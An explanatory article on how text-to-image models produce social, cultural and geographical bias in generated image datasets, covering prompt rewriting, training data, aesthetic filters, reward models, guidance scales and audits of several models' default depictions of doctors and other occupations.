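# Social, cultural and geographical bias in datasets made with text-to-image models, and the limits of diversity safeguards

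## How a generated image dataset is made, and what counts as bias in it

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. People use these models to make single images and also collections, called generated datasets, such as illustrations for a textbook or images for training or testing another model. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so there is plenty of material for such datasets.

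A text-to-image model makes up every person, room and street in a generated dataset, including details the prompt leaves out, and its images tend to follow patterns. Research on bias in these datasets studies patterns in who is shown doing which job, how a country is depicted, and which customs are presented as ordinary.

In this invented example, a medical publisher wants 1,000 images of "a doctor at work" for its textbooks and plans to release the set for others to use.

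### From prompt to released dataset

The publisher begins by writing prompts. "A doctor at work" is an underspecified prompt because it leaves open attributes that the image must show anyway, such as the doctor's apparent sex, age and skin tone, and the room around them. A model's default is what it tends to show for an open attribute. The publisher can specify these attributes ("a woman doctor in her fifties at a clinic in Dakar") or accept the defaults. For example, it might use "a doctor at work" for 900 images and "a doctor at work in Turkey" for another 100. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 images of eye doctors. Their prompts specified the subspecialty and the continent but left the person's attributes open, because they wanted to measure the defaults.

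In many systems, a language model then rewrites the prompt before the image is generated. This step, called prompt revision, can improve results. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model with public weights. On prompts whose content the model has to infer, rewriting raised the share of requirements the images met from 37.7% to 50.8%. On prompts that only needed more detail, the gain was small, from 69.3% to 72.1%. In one of their examples, "a cherry tree in winter" becomes a long description with bare branches, light snow and perhaps an overcast sky.

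The rewriter's instructions set how much it may add to a prompt. *PromptSMC* (2026), a paper on varying images through rewritten prompts, includes both strict and loose instructions. One is to change only the wording and photographic presentation, without adding objects or attributes, so the doctor stays unspecified. Another is to make the prompt more detailed and descriptive while keeping its original intent. The rewriter might then add a grey-haired man and a white coat, and the publisher might never see the revised text.

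The text encoder, a language model, then converts the prompt into lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word. These numbers guide every later step. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, that if the encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men, the range of likely images narrows before generation starts. The publisher has little control over this step beyond choosing the model, because the encoder comes with it.

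The image itself starts as random noise. Many current models learn to remove noise by a method called flow matching. During training, the developers blend a real image x₀ with noise ε in some proportion σ:

x_σ = (1 − σ) x₀ + σ ε

The network receives the blend and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the image towards the noise. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise (σ = 1) and takes small steps in the opposite direction until σ reaches 0, with the encoded prompt influencing the predicted direction at each step. Training and generation both use a compressed format, which a decoder finally expands into pixels. Fresh noise gives a different picture, so one short phrase can produce 900 pictures of doctors. The publisher chooses the model, the number of steps and how strictly the image should follow the prompt. The generated pictures reproduce regularities that the network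 absorbed from its training images, which were mostly collected from the web. Smith and colleagues suspect that compression also contributes to bias, because it may discard fine detail such as particular skin tones or cultural objects.

The publisher then discards some of the generated images under its own rules, and the provider's safety filter may already have blocked others. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, described the biases of such filters as poorly understood and largely undocumented. As an example of a publisher's rule, Lee, Morcos and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians*, discarded every picture with a partial face or more than one identifiable face and generated replacements until they had 1,000. This rule is sensible when someone has to label the doctor in each image. Applied to "a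 doctor at work", though, it would remove ward rounds, many consultations and most operating-theatre scenes, where masks cover faces, and leave a set of portraits.

At release, the publisher decides what information to include with the images. It can provide the original prompts, the revised prompts, the model version, the dates and the filtering rules, or it can release only a folder titled "Doctors at work". Gandhi and colleagues warn that viewers often take generic pictures of clinicians as based on reality, and a folder with only that title encourages them to do so.

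### Three kinds of bias, four kinds of fault

Social bias concerns the people shown. In the publisher's set, 700 of the 1,000 doctors look like men. Cultural bias concerns the customs and objects shown as normal. In the 900 pictures with no country named, the patient always sits alone with the doctor, though in many places relatives come along. Geographical bias concerns the places shown. The same 900 pictures would show it if nearly all of them were set in the kind of hospital found in a wealthy Western city. Researchers have studied cultural and geographical bias less than social bias. The *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) sorted 36 papers by gender presentation, skin tone and "geo-cultural" bias, and found very few on the last.

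Those names identify what is skewed. The faults below are ways a dataset can go wrong, and it can have any one of them without the others.

The simplest kind of bias is unequal shares, where a group appears more or less often than it should according to some reference. It can be detected by counting, which is the method most published audits use.

Stereotyping means showing a group through a fixed set of familiar traits. Gandhi and colleagues found that 17% of their generated eye doctors were shown with a stethoscope, compared with 2% of those in search engine results, and 68% were shown with a white coat, compared with 53%. Eye doctors have little use for a stethoscope, but it appears in the images because people associate it with doctors. The publisher's set could contain exactly 500 women and still stereotype them if all the women were comforting children while the men performed surgery.

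Flattening means showing a culture or place through a narrow range of content, whatever the prompt is about. Suppose 90 of the 100 pictures of Turkish clinics show a minaret through the window. Each picture is plausible, since some Turkish clinics do have that view, but together they reduce the country to one kind of landmark.

A dataset can also contain factual errors about a culture, which can be identified from a single image. If one of the Turkish images shows a field clinic of the national relief society under a red cross, it is wrong, because the society's emblem is a red crescent.

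### The reference distribution

Whether 30% women is too few depends on the standard used. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, and note that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For shares, the standard is a reference distribution, which is the set of shares the images are compared with. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, measure the gap between each studied group's share in the generated images and its share in the reference, and report the largest gap. For a single attribute with two values, this is |p − r|, where p is the generated share and r is the reference share.

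For the publisher, p is 0.30 and r is not yet settled. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes women's share of doctors by country. The GMC's *More female than male doctors for first time ever in the UK* (2025) breaks down the British register by specialty and gives the make-up of each new class of medical students. Lee and colleagues give the American figure.

| Reference | Women in the reference | The set's 30% compared with it |
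|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 20 points too few |
| Doctors in Japan, 2023 | about 25% | about 5 points too many |
| Physicians in the United States, 2023 | 38% | 8 points too few |
| Licensed doctors in the UK, February 2025 | 50.04% | 20 points too few |
| Surgeons in the UK | 16.9% | 13 points too many |
| Stated target: match the UK's 2023/24 student intake | 60% | 30 points too few |

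The images are the same in every row.

The argument for using workforce statistics as the benchmark is that a picture set meant to represent a profession misinforms if it departs from the facts in either direction. Many users seem to agree. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked 719 Americans to estimate the real share of men or women in several categories, including chief executives, firefighters and nurses. Each participant then saw eleven images of ten people from one category, ranging from no women to ten, and judged which mix was appropriate. On average, the answers stayed close to what people believed the real share to be. For chief executives, the average answer was about 14 points closer to parity than the believed share, but only 5% of all responses were an even split where the participant thought the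 real one was uneven. In another 14%, participants chose to show only the dominant sex, apparently as the typical example.

This is evidence about preference, as Richter and colleagues say, and it does not settle which standard is right. It is also evidence about perceived reality, which images can alter. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about the make-up of real groups, so large numbers of generated images of doctors could shift the perceptions that users then want images to match.

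The main reply to the accuracy argument is that the statistics can themselves be a product of unfair treatment. *FairT2I* (2025) proposes a method for rebalancing the people in generated images. The method can use employment figures as its target, but the paper cautions that those figures partly reflect workplace discrimination and limited access to education. On this view, a textbook whose images match the figures presents the effects of past exclusion as normal.

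Accuracy also depends on which statistic is used as the reference. Women make up 27.3% of senior physicians in American adult intensive care and 34.7% of the trainees, according to *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (2026), so an image set with 30% women would be above the first figure and below the second. The choice can change a study's main result. *Generative AI in Medicine* (2025) found women significantly under-represented in 6 of 19 specialties when compared with practising physicians, and in 12 of 19 when compared with current residents. The possible figures can differ even more outside medicine. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) uses 46% as the share of women among American cleaners, which combines janitors (about 29%) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%). The result can also depend on which country's statistics are used. *BAFIS* (2026), an audit with English and German prompts,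 found no excess bias relative to German labour statistics, whereas earlier work had found an excess relative to American ones.

A target of equal shares needs no data, so it works for subjects on which nobody keeps statistics, and it doesn't make either sex the default for a doctor. But it doesn't account for context. Jung and colleagues give the example of a player at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, a men's tournament, where a measure should not penalise a model for showing no women. Smith and colleagues note that a dataset can reach 50/50 and still serve one group badly. This could happen if the women in it were only ever shown comforting children.

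A dataset's makers can set a target distribution based on what the dataset is for. The publisher might argue that its pictures should match the people entering medicine, because its readers are students who will practise for decades. Danks and London similarly argue that a developer who does not want a healthcare system to preserve an unjust status quo may deliberately train it on the desired distribution rather than the actual one. But the choice of target needs to be justified, and Smith and colleagues find that most studies don't justify theirs, whether they aim at parity or at labour statistics. They also want a tolerance, so that a dataset can pass or fail, because without one any narrowing of the gap can count as success.

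*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophical paper, raises a more basic objection, that calling an algorithm biased often imposes a contested moral standard on other people, who are owed a justification they could accept. This objection is much stronger against an audit that reports "bias" without stating its reference than against one that reports "20 points below equal shares", because a reader can accept the latter as a measurement while rejecting equal shares as a goal.

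Scholars disagree about when to speak of bias, according to the Bavarian research institute bidt, but cases that greatly exaggerate a group difference are generally uncontroversial. Lee and colleagues generated images of 1,000 physicians in early 2024, and 7% were women, a lower share than in any row of the table. If the share were 30%, whether the set counted as biased would depend on which row was used as the reference. The publisher should therefore name its reference before counting, so that it can't later pick the row that makes the set look best.

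### Why one image seldom shows bias

A single image can't show that a dataset is biased. An image of a man in a white coat could come from a set of 1,000 doctors that includes 500, 700 or 999 men. A model that showed women exactly half the time would still produce a man half the time, and ten men in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. The image also can't get the doctor's gender wrong, because, as Luccioni and colleagues stress, the invented people in these images have no inherent gender or ethnicity, only features that viewers read as signs of one. "Thirty per cent women" therefore means that a viewer sees a woman in 300 of the 1,000 images. Stereotyping and flattening also depend on repetition, so one stethoscope or one minaret isn't evidence of either.

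The exceptions are images that contradict an established fact. The red cross on the Turkish clinic is an error even in a single image. So are the racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 that Google's Gemini produced, because the prompt named a time and an army whose racial make-up is documented.

If bias is a property of a set of images, its size also depends on which images the set includes. Of the eye doctors that Gandhi and colleagues generated, 69% were men, close to the real figure of 71% to 73%. But that total averages two tools that showed too many men, DALL·E 3 (79%) and Grok-2 (84%), with two that showed too few, Firefly (54%) and Midjourney (57%).

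## How training images, quality filters and guidance tilt the output

The tools that generated pictures of eye doctors had such different defaults because their developers built and set them up differently. Developers choose the training images, often filter them for quality, and set how strongly the program pushes each picture towards its prompt. Researchers can examine these choices closely only where developers publish their data and weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models such as Stable Diffusion and from public collections of web images.

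### Where the training images come from

Each training image comes paired with a caption. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) worked out which countries these pairs show. They searched three large collections with English captions (Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M) for 20 everyday things, including houses, kitchens, roads, beaches, wedding dresses and flags. For each thing, they took up to a million captions from each collection.

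A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out any place name in a caption. The program looked up the closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places, and the language model chose a country from the results. The rest of the caption helps it choose, because there is a Cambridge in England and another in the United States, and "Buffalo" may be an animal. A separate classifier then removed images that didn't show the object being studied, since a caption about the people in a house may come with a picture of the people alone. The team tested the country step on 5,000 captions they had labelled by hand. Of the countries it named, 91% were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have found.

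Among captions that name a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0%, compared with 3.8% for African countries and 1.8% for South American countries. The number of images per country correlates strongly with GDP, at 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and much more weakly with population, at 0.26 in Re-LAION.

Part of this imbalance comes from using English captions. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share is 26.4%, second to Europe's 40.9%. A developer who trains only on English captions therefore leaves out many of the web's pictures of South America.

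Having many images of a country doesn't guarantee variety. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its images are less diverse. They mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges, while the Mexican ones cover a wider range of subjects, including police and migrants. The loss of variety can thus begin in the training data, even for a rich and well-photographed country.

To test a model trained on such data, Basu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early version trained on LAION's English captions. They generated 250 images for each combination of thing and country, with prompts such as "photo of a car in India", and compared them with real images from the collection. The generated images were moderately realistic, since many resembled a real image. But they covered almost none of the real variety, because almost no real images resembled a generated one. For example,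 the generated cars in India were old and dilapidated, while the real photographs showed many kinds of car. The short prompts may explain some of this gap, because they often produced close-ups, whereas web photographs show the same things in many settings.

Captions are limited evidence about a collection, because 55% to 60% of them name no place, and for kitchens the figure is above 80%. The images without a named place matter a great deal for defaults, because a prompt such as "a doctor at work" names no place either. If Americans seldom say that a kitchen is in America, these images could be even more American than the ones with a named place, but the captions don't show whether they are, or who took a photograph and for whom. None of the 20 things is a clinic or a doctor, and the developers of DALL·E and Google's Imagen keep their training data closed, so the medical publisher can't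 use these figures to determine its own model's geographical bias.

### What a quality filter keeps

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. LAION, the non-profit organisation behind several of these collections, built the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which estimates how highly people would rate an image's looks on a scale of 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images with scores of at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on that selection. A stricter selection keeps only the roughly 625,000 images with scores of at least 6.5. Researchers often use this smaller set to fine-tune image models, which means training existing models further.

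*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines which images pass the 6.5 threshold. Images whose captions mention women pass more often than chance would predict, and those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people pass less often. Images whose captions mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians are also more likely to pass than those whose captions mention Muslims or Jews. In the strict selection, 15,706 captions mention women, 102 contain "gay" or "gays", and none contains "non-binary".

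The filter selects for looks, so the result for women does not necessarily correct the shortage of women in pictures of doctors. A selection could contain many more glamorous portraits of women without adding any pictures of women working in hospitals. Taylor and colleagues connect the filter's choices to the long habit in Western art of depicting women for male viewers.

They also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a preference for Western taste, but a simple preference for the West would not explain why Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, at 4.29, compared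 with 4.71 for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Much of the effect probably comes from the medium, because the predictor gives high scores to realistic flat pictures and low scores to photographs of objects. The filter would still remove many images from any culture whose best-known art is sculpture, pottery or textiles.

The predictor learned from ratings by a rather narrow group of people. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site, where members voted on one another's pictures between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 volunteer AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The rest were web images rated by 18 enthusiasts and collected to improve how the predictor scores pictures containing text. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, gave the three sources equal weight because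 he liked the results best that way.

Publishers and developers also use similar scoring programs at later stages. A publisher might generate four images of a doctor for each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, or a developer might train a model to produce images that score well. Scoring programs used for training are called reward models, and several were themselves trained on people's choices between generated images.

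Researchers disagree about whether such scores favour particular groups. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested the LAION predictor and three reward models, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces in small steps, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. With the LAION predictor and PickScore, the unaltered photograph scored near the top, and the score fell in both directions. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores by a similar amount. Xu concludes that these two programs reward fidelity, meaning closeness to the original photograph, and do not strongly favour lighter or darker skin. ImageReward and HPSv2 did not show this pattern clearly.

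In the same test on 54 generated faces, the LAION predictor instead gave higher scores to darker skin, and picking the best of four versions shifted the chosen skin tone by about one level on a six-level scale. This shift disappeared on real faces. Xu attributes the difference to the way the image model renders skin of different lightness, so a test that uses only generated faces can get both the direction and the size of a scorer's bias wrong.

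Xu's method can't rule out a preference between groups. It compares each photograph only with altered copies of itself. If a scorer added half a point to every picture of a white person, the original and its copies would all get the bonus, and the curve would look the same. Xu accepts that skin lightness is only one part of how people perceive race, and that the results neither confirm nor refute findings about whole groups.

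Those findings come from Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, an audit of reward models presented at the computer vision conference CVPR. In one experiment, they paired images of people from different groups with prompts that mentioned no group, then repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. With ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as White after these adjustments. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points on average for women and 7 for men.

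Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored matched pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. For pictures of people at work, the scores correlated with women's share of each job in the United States. Such a scorer would tend to give a picture of a woman in a mostly male job a lower score than an equally good picture of a man.

This evidence for group bias is stronger than Xu's evidence against it, because it compares groups directly. But the 80% figure comes from repeatedly adjusting the noise to raise a score. That has a much stronger effect than choosing the best of four finished images, so the publisher should expect a smaller shift from choosing.

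The instructions given to raters may also matter. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that scores from several preference-trained models rise with the attractiveness of the face. The link was weakest for ImageReward, whose rater instructions put the least weight on personal taste.

### How guidance sharpens a tendency

Guidance is a technique that makes an image fit its prompt more strongly. At each step of generation, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt. The program then exaggerates the difference between them:

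guided prediction = empty + w × (prompted − empty)

The guidance scale is w. At w = 1, the empty prediction cancels out and the result is the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, the program moves past that prediction in the direction of the prompt. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists default scales of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for the tested version of FLUX.2. Higher scales usually give cleaner images that match the prompt better but vary less.

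An idealised formula shows why guidance can also change who appears:

p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)^w

Here x is an image and c is the prompt. The term p(x) is how common the image is without a prompt, and p(c|x) is how well the prompt fits it. The formula raises p(c|x) to the power w, and ∝ means the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model produces two types of face equally often without a prompt, and one type fits "doctor" twice as well as the other. At a guidance scale of w = 1, they appear in a ratio of 2:1, so the better-fitting type makes up 67% of the doctors. At w = 3, the ratio is 2³, or 8:1, and that type's share rises to 89%, although the network itself has not changed. At w = 7.5, the formula would give about 181:1, and the other type would almost disappear.

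The outcome also depends on what the model shows without a prompt. Suppose 62% of the people it shows for an empty prompt are women, but only 55% are for a certain job at w = 1. The job's prompt fits men better because it lowers women's share, even though women are still the majority. Guidance strengthens that effect, and at w = 3 the formula gives 41% women.

Kim and colleagues generated faces for a range of jobs at low and high guidance scales. On FLUX.2, raising guidance increased the share of men in 96.2% of the tests on jobs that are mostly male in the United States, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of the tests on mostly female jobs. The figures for Stable Diffusion 3 were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%. In both models, women's share tended to fall with more guidance unless it started above roughly 61% to 63%. Kim and colleagues trace this to the models' tendency to show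 women when the prompt is empty. When they adjusted the empty prompt to reduce that tendency, the difference between male and female jobs shrank.

Real image generators don't follow the formula exactly, partly because guidance acts on noisy, half-finished images. A noisy image could still become any of several finished ones, so its fit to the prompt is an average over them. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting mismatch. In the doctor example, suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become either type of face, with fits of 2 and 1. Applying the formula to the finished images cubes each fit and then averages, giving (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5. Guidance on the noisy image averages first and then cubes, giving 1.5³, or about 3.4.

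The method used to remove the noise also affects the range of images. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) proves that two common methods, DDPM and DDIM, can produce different ranges with guidance, even though they produce the same range without it. It also proves that in some cases neither method matches the formula.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses guidance in a simplified mathematical model and tests the resulting predictions on large image models. Guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each kind of image. It also pulls the results towards the picture that the program would make if it started from zero noise. This pull is limited, so the images become more alike but not identical. For the publisher, a high scale could therefore mean both more exaggerated doctors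 and fewer kinds of doctor. The formula indicates the likely direction of the change, but the publisher would need to count the images to measure its size.

### Do models amplify the skew or copy it?

A model amplifies a gender imbalance if it shows a smaller share of women in a job than its training images do, and copies the imbalance if the share is about the same. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that whether a model appears to amplify or copy an imbalance depends heavily on which training images its output is compared with.

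They generated images of people in 62 occupations with early versions of Stable Diffusion, and compared them with training images whose captions mentioned the same occupations. For each occupation they calculated

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, which gives 40 − 25, or 15 points of amplification. The average across occupations was 12.57 points.

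But the training captions were unlike the prompts. More than half of them stated the person's gender, and they did so more often when that gender was unusual for the job. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women contained a gender word, compared with 30% of those for men. Among engineers whose captions did not state a gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images.

Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in stages. Leaving out captions with gender words reduced the average amplification to 8.66 points. Using only the remaining captions that resembled the prompts reduced it to 4.35. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68. On this evidence, the model mostly reproduced the gender imbalance in its data, and much of the apparent amplification came from comparing short, neutral prompts with more detailed captions.

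This is a good defence of the network, but it doesn't help the publisher much, because people who ask for "an engineer" still get 10% women. Wording can also affect the results in ways that are hard to predict. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) later tested the link to training data on a much larger scale. They used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of almost 200 million people in a LAION collection, and counted how often men and women appeared with particular words in the captions. A straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in versions of Stable Diffusion and CLIP (a model that matches images with text) trained on the collection, which leaves room for other causes.

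Experiments that control the training data show that some models amplify imbalances in it. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained models on sets of handwritten sixes and nines mixed in different proportions. The simplest model roughly reproduced the proportions, while deeper ones exaggerated the majority digit's share. Models trained on celebrity portraits, 58% of which showed women, behaved similarly. These models took no prompts, so neither wording nor guidance can explain the result.

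Generation settings can also make a model amplify the bias in its training data rather than just reproduce it. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained models on digits with coloured backgrounds, where they knew how often each digit appeared with its usual colour. Compared with its training data, a model could show the usual pairing less often at low guidance scales and with few steps, but the same model showed it more often at higher scales. They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer and varied only the number of steps. The share of images that fitted the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, and it kept rising after a standard measure of image quality had levelled off.

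Asking whether a model amplifies bias therefore makes little sense unless we state its settings. Kim and colleagues suggest splitting the total gap into the part present at a reference guidance scale, such as w = 1, and the part that guidance adds. Suppose the publisher wants 50% women, and its model produces 38% at w = 1 and 30% at w = 4. Of the 20 percentage points missing at w = 4, 12 come from the model and 8 from guidance.

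Retraining a model to be fairer may not stop the guidance scale from shifting its output. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for gender balance. They varied the guidance scale from 2.5 to 12.5, using the default of 7.5 as the reference, and the share of women in a typical occupation still moved by 19.3 percentage points.

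## Who appears when the prompt leaves the person open

Researchers usually measure a model's defaults with neutral prompts, which name a person, a job or an activity but leave sex, age and ethnicity open. They keep the wording fixed, generate many images and count who appears. If 77 of 100 pictures for "a photo of a doctor" show people who look like men, they estimate the default at 77% men. Another 100 pictures would give a slightly different count. When the true share is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 images and about 22 points with 20.

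Much of this work goes back to two audits from 2023. Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion produced racial and gender stereotypes even for simple, neutral prompts. Luccioni and colleagues found that several models showed mostly men and mostly white people across about 150 occupations. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik, 2023) explains that neutral prompts are useful because they show a model's bias without the influence of whoever writes the prompt. When asked for a "person", DALL-E 2 showed men in 70% of its pictures, while the first version of Stable Diffusion showed women in 66%.

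### Twenty jobs in four generations of Stable Diffusion

*Newer Is Not Fairer* applies the test to four generations of Stable Diffusion: 1.5, 2.1, XL (usually called SDXL) and 3 Medium. The researchers chose ten jobs that men have historically dominated in the United States and ten that women have. They wrote five wordings for each job, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon", and generated 20 images per wording with each model. Each model therefore produced 100 images per job, and the four models produced 8,000 in all. A face-analysis program, DeepFace, labelled each image as showing a man or a woman. One of the researchers checked 50 labels by hand and agreed with 48.

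| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all jobs | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Average shortfall of women against the US workforce | 27.1 points | 27.6 points | 31.2 points | 20.4 points |
| The same shortfall in historically female jobs | 41.1 points | 39.8 points | 45.9 points | 26.0 points |
| Average distance from an even split | 28.9 points | 31.5 points | 32.5 points | 29.1 points |
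| White people, all jobs | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |

Across the four models, 76.4% of the images showed men. Even for the ten historically female jobs, 57.6% did. Women are 92% of American hair stylists but 31% of those in SDXL's images. They are 48% of American scientists but between 1% and 18% of the generated ones, depending on the model. The models exaggerate some stereotypes, but they also have a general tendency to show men, and in many jobs it outweighs the stereotype. Without that tendency, nearly all the generated hair stylists would be women.

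Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has the smallest share of men and the smallest shortfall of women against the workforce, but its average distance from an even split is no better than that of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first two rows of the table give almost the same information because women's average share across the 20 workforce figures is about 50%, so each extra point of men adds about a point to the shortfall. Distance from an even split can stay the same when the share of men falls, because a job that moves from 60% men to 40% men is still 10 points away.

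In the published averages, men's share of the historically female jobs fell from about 60% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 45% in 3 Medium, the newest model. Their share of the historically male jobs stayed at about 94% to 95%, and for pilots it rose from between 80% and 88% in the earlier models to 98%. A publisher who switched from 1.5 to 3 Medium would get more women teachers and social workers but hardly any more women engineers.

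The researchers also report that newer models are more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of men's share across the five wordings averaged 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 in 3 Medium. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because chance variation is larger when the true share is closer to 50%. With 20 images per wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points at a true share of 50%, but only about 4 at 97%. Some jobs moved closer to an even split in the newest model, so its figure would have risen somewhat even if wording had no effect.

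A small test compared OpenAI's GPT-image-1 with the open models on five jobs, using one prompt wording and 20 images per job. Men made up 80% of GPT-image-1's programmers, compared with 97% to 100% in the open models, and 70% of its firefighters, compared with 94% to 100%. All 20 of its construction workers were men. Its average across the five jobs was 70% men, compared with 84.5% for the open models. (The paper's text gives 68.5%, but 100 images can't produce that share.) The researchers chose the five jobs because they were the most stereotyped in the open models' results, which tends to make any model tested afterwards look less skewed by comparison. They treat the comparison as exploratory, and it supports little more than a guess that GPT-image-1 is somewhat less skewed.

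### Are newer models fairer?

In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict the title of *Newer Is Not Fairer*. They tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024 and concluded that general-purpose (foundation) models were becoming less biased, while models tuned for art or anime were becoming more biased.

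Their test contains no count of people. For each model, they generated three pictures of each of 100 random objects and calculated three scores. The hallucination score compares the objects in the prompt with the objects in an automatic caption of the image:

hallucination = 1 − (objects in both ÷ objects in either)

If the prompt is "an apple on a table" and the caption mentions an apple, a table and a bowl, one of the three objects was not requested, so the score is 0.33. A second score measures whether a few unrequested objects recur across the images. The third is how often a classifier fails to recognise the requested object. A model would do badly on this test if it put a tree behind every apple, but would lose nothing by making every engineer a man.

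Both results can therefore be right. A model can get better at drawing only what the prompt asks for while the people it adds by default stay the same. The choice of models also matters, because Vice and colleagues included Stable Diffusion 3.5, which was too large for the hardware used for *Newer Is Not Fairer*. The studies partly agree on the models they share. SDXL has the most men in *Newer Is Not Fairer* and scores worse than Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and 3.5 in the study by Vice and colleagues. But Vice and colleagues list SDXL as a photo-realism model, so its poor score doesn't count against the improving trend for foundation models.

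Counts of the people in generated images show little steady progress toward balance. *BAFIS* measured how far the images from five models were from an even split of men and women across 151 occupations, and compared two of the models with an earlier audit of their predecessors. DALL-E 3 scored 0.195, compared with 0.198 for DALL-E 2, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.381, compared with 0.362 for an earlier Stable Diffusion. The prompts and labelling methods may have differed between the audits, so these small changes mean little, but neither model family shows a large improvement.

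Model family matters more than release date. In *BAFIS*, DALL-E 3 showed men and women about equally often, FLUX.1-dev showed more women, and Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium all showed more than 55% men. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found too many men in two Stable Diffusion models, more balanced results in Meta's Emu, and too many women in DALL-E. They noticed that OpenAI's system changed their prompts before generating the images, which may explain the DALL-E result. If so, they measured the default of the whole product, and the same image model could produce a different gender balance with a different prompt rewriter.

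### "A person" in two commercial models

Most of these audits use prompts that name an occupation. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) used four prompts that did not: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". He generated 400 images per prompt with each of two models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, for a total of 3,200. He used the versions available in late January 2026.

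| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini showed women in 93.7% of its images, while GPT showed men in 70.6%. GPT's default also depends heavily on how the prompt refers to the person. It showed almost no women for "a human being" but more women than men for "someone", so a test that used only one of these wordings would give a misleading picture of the model.

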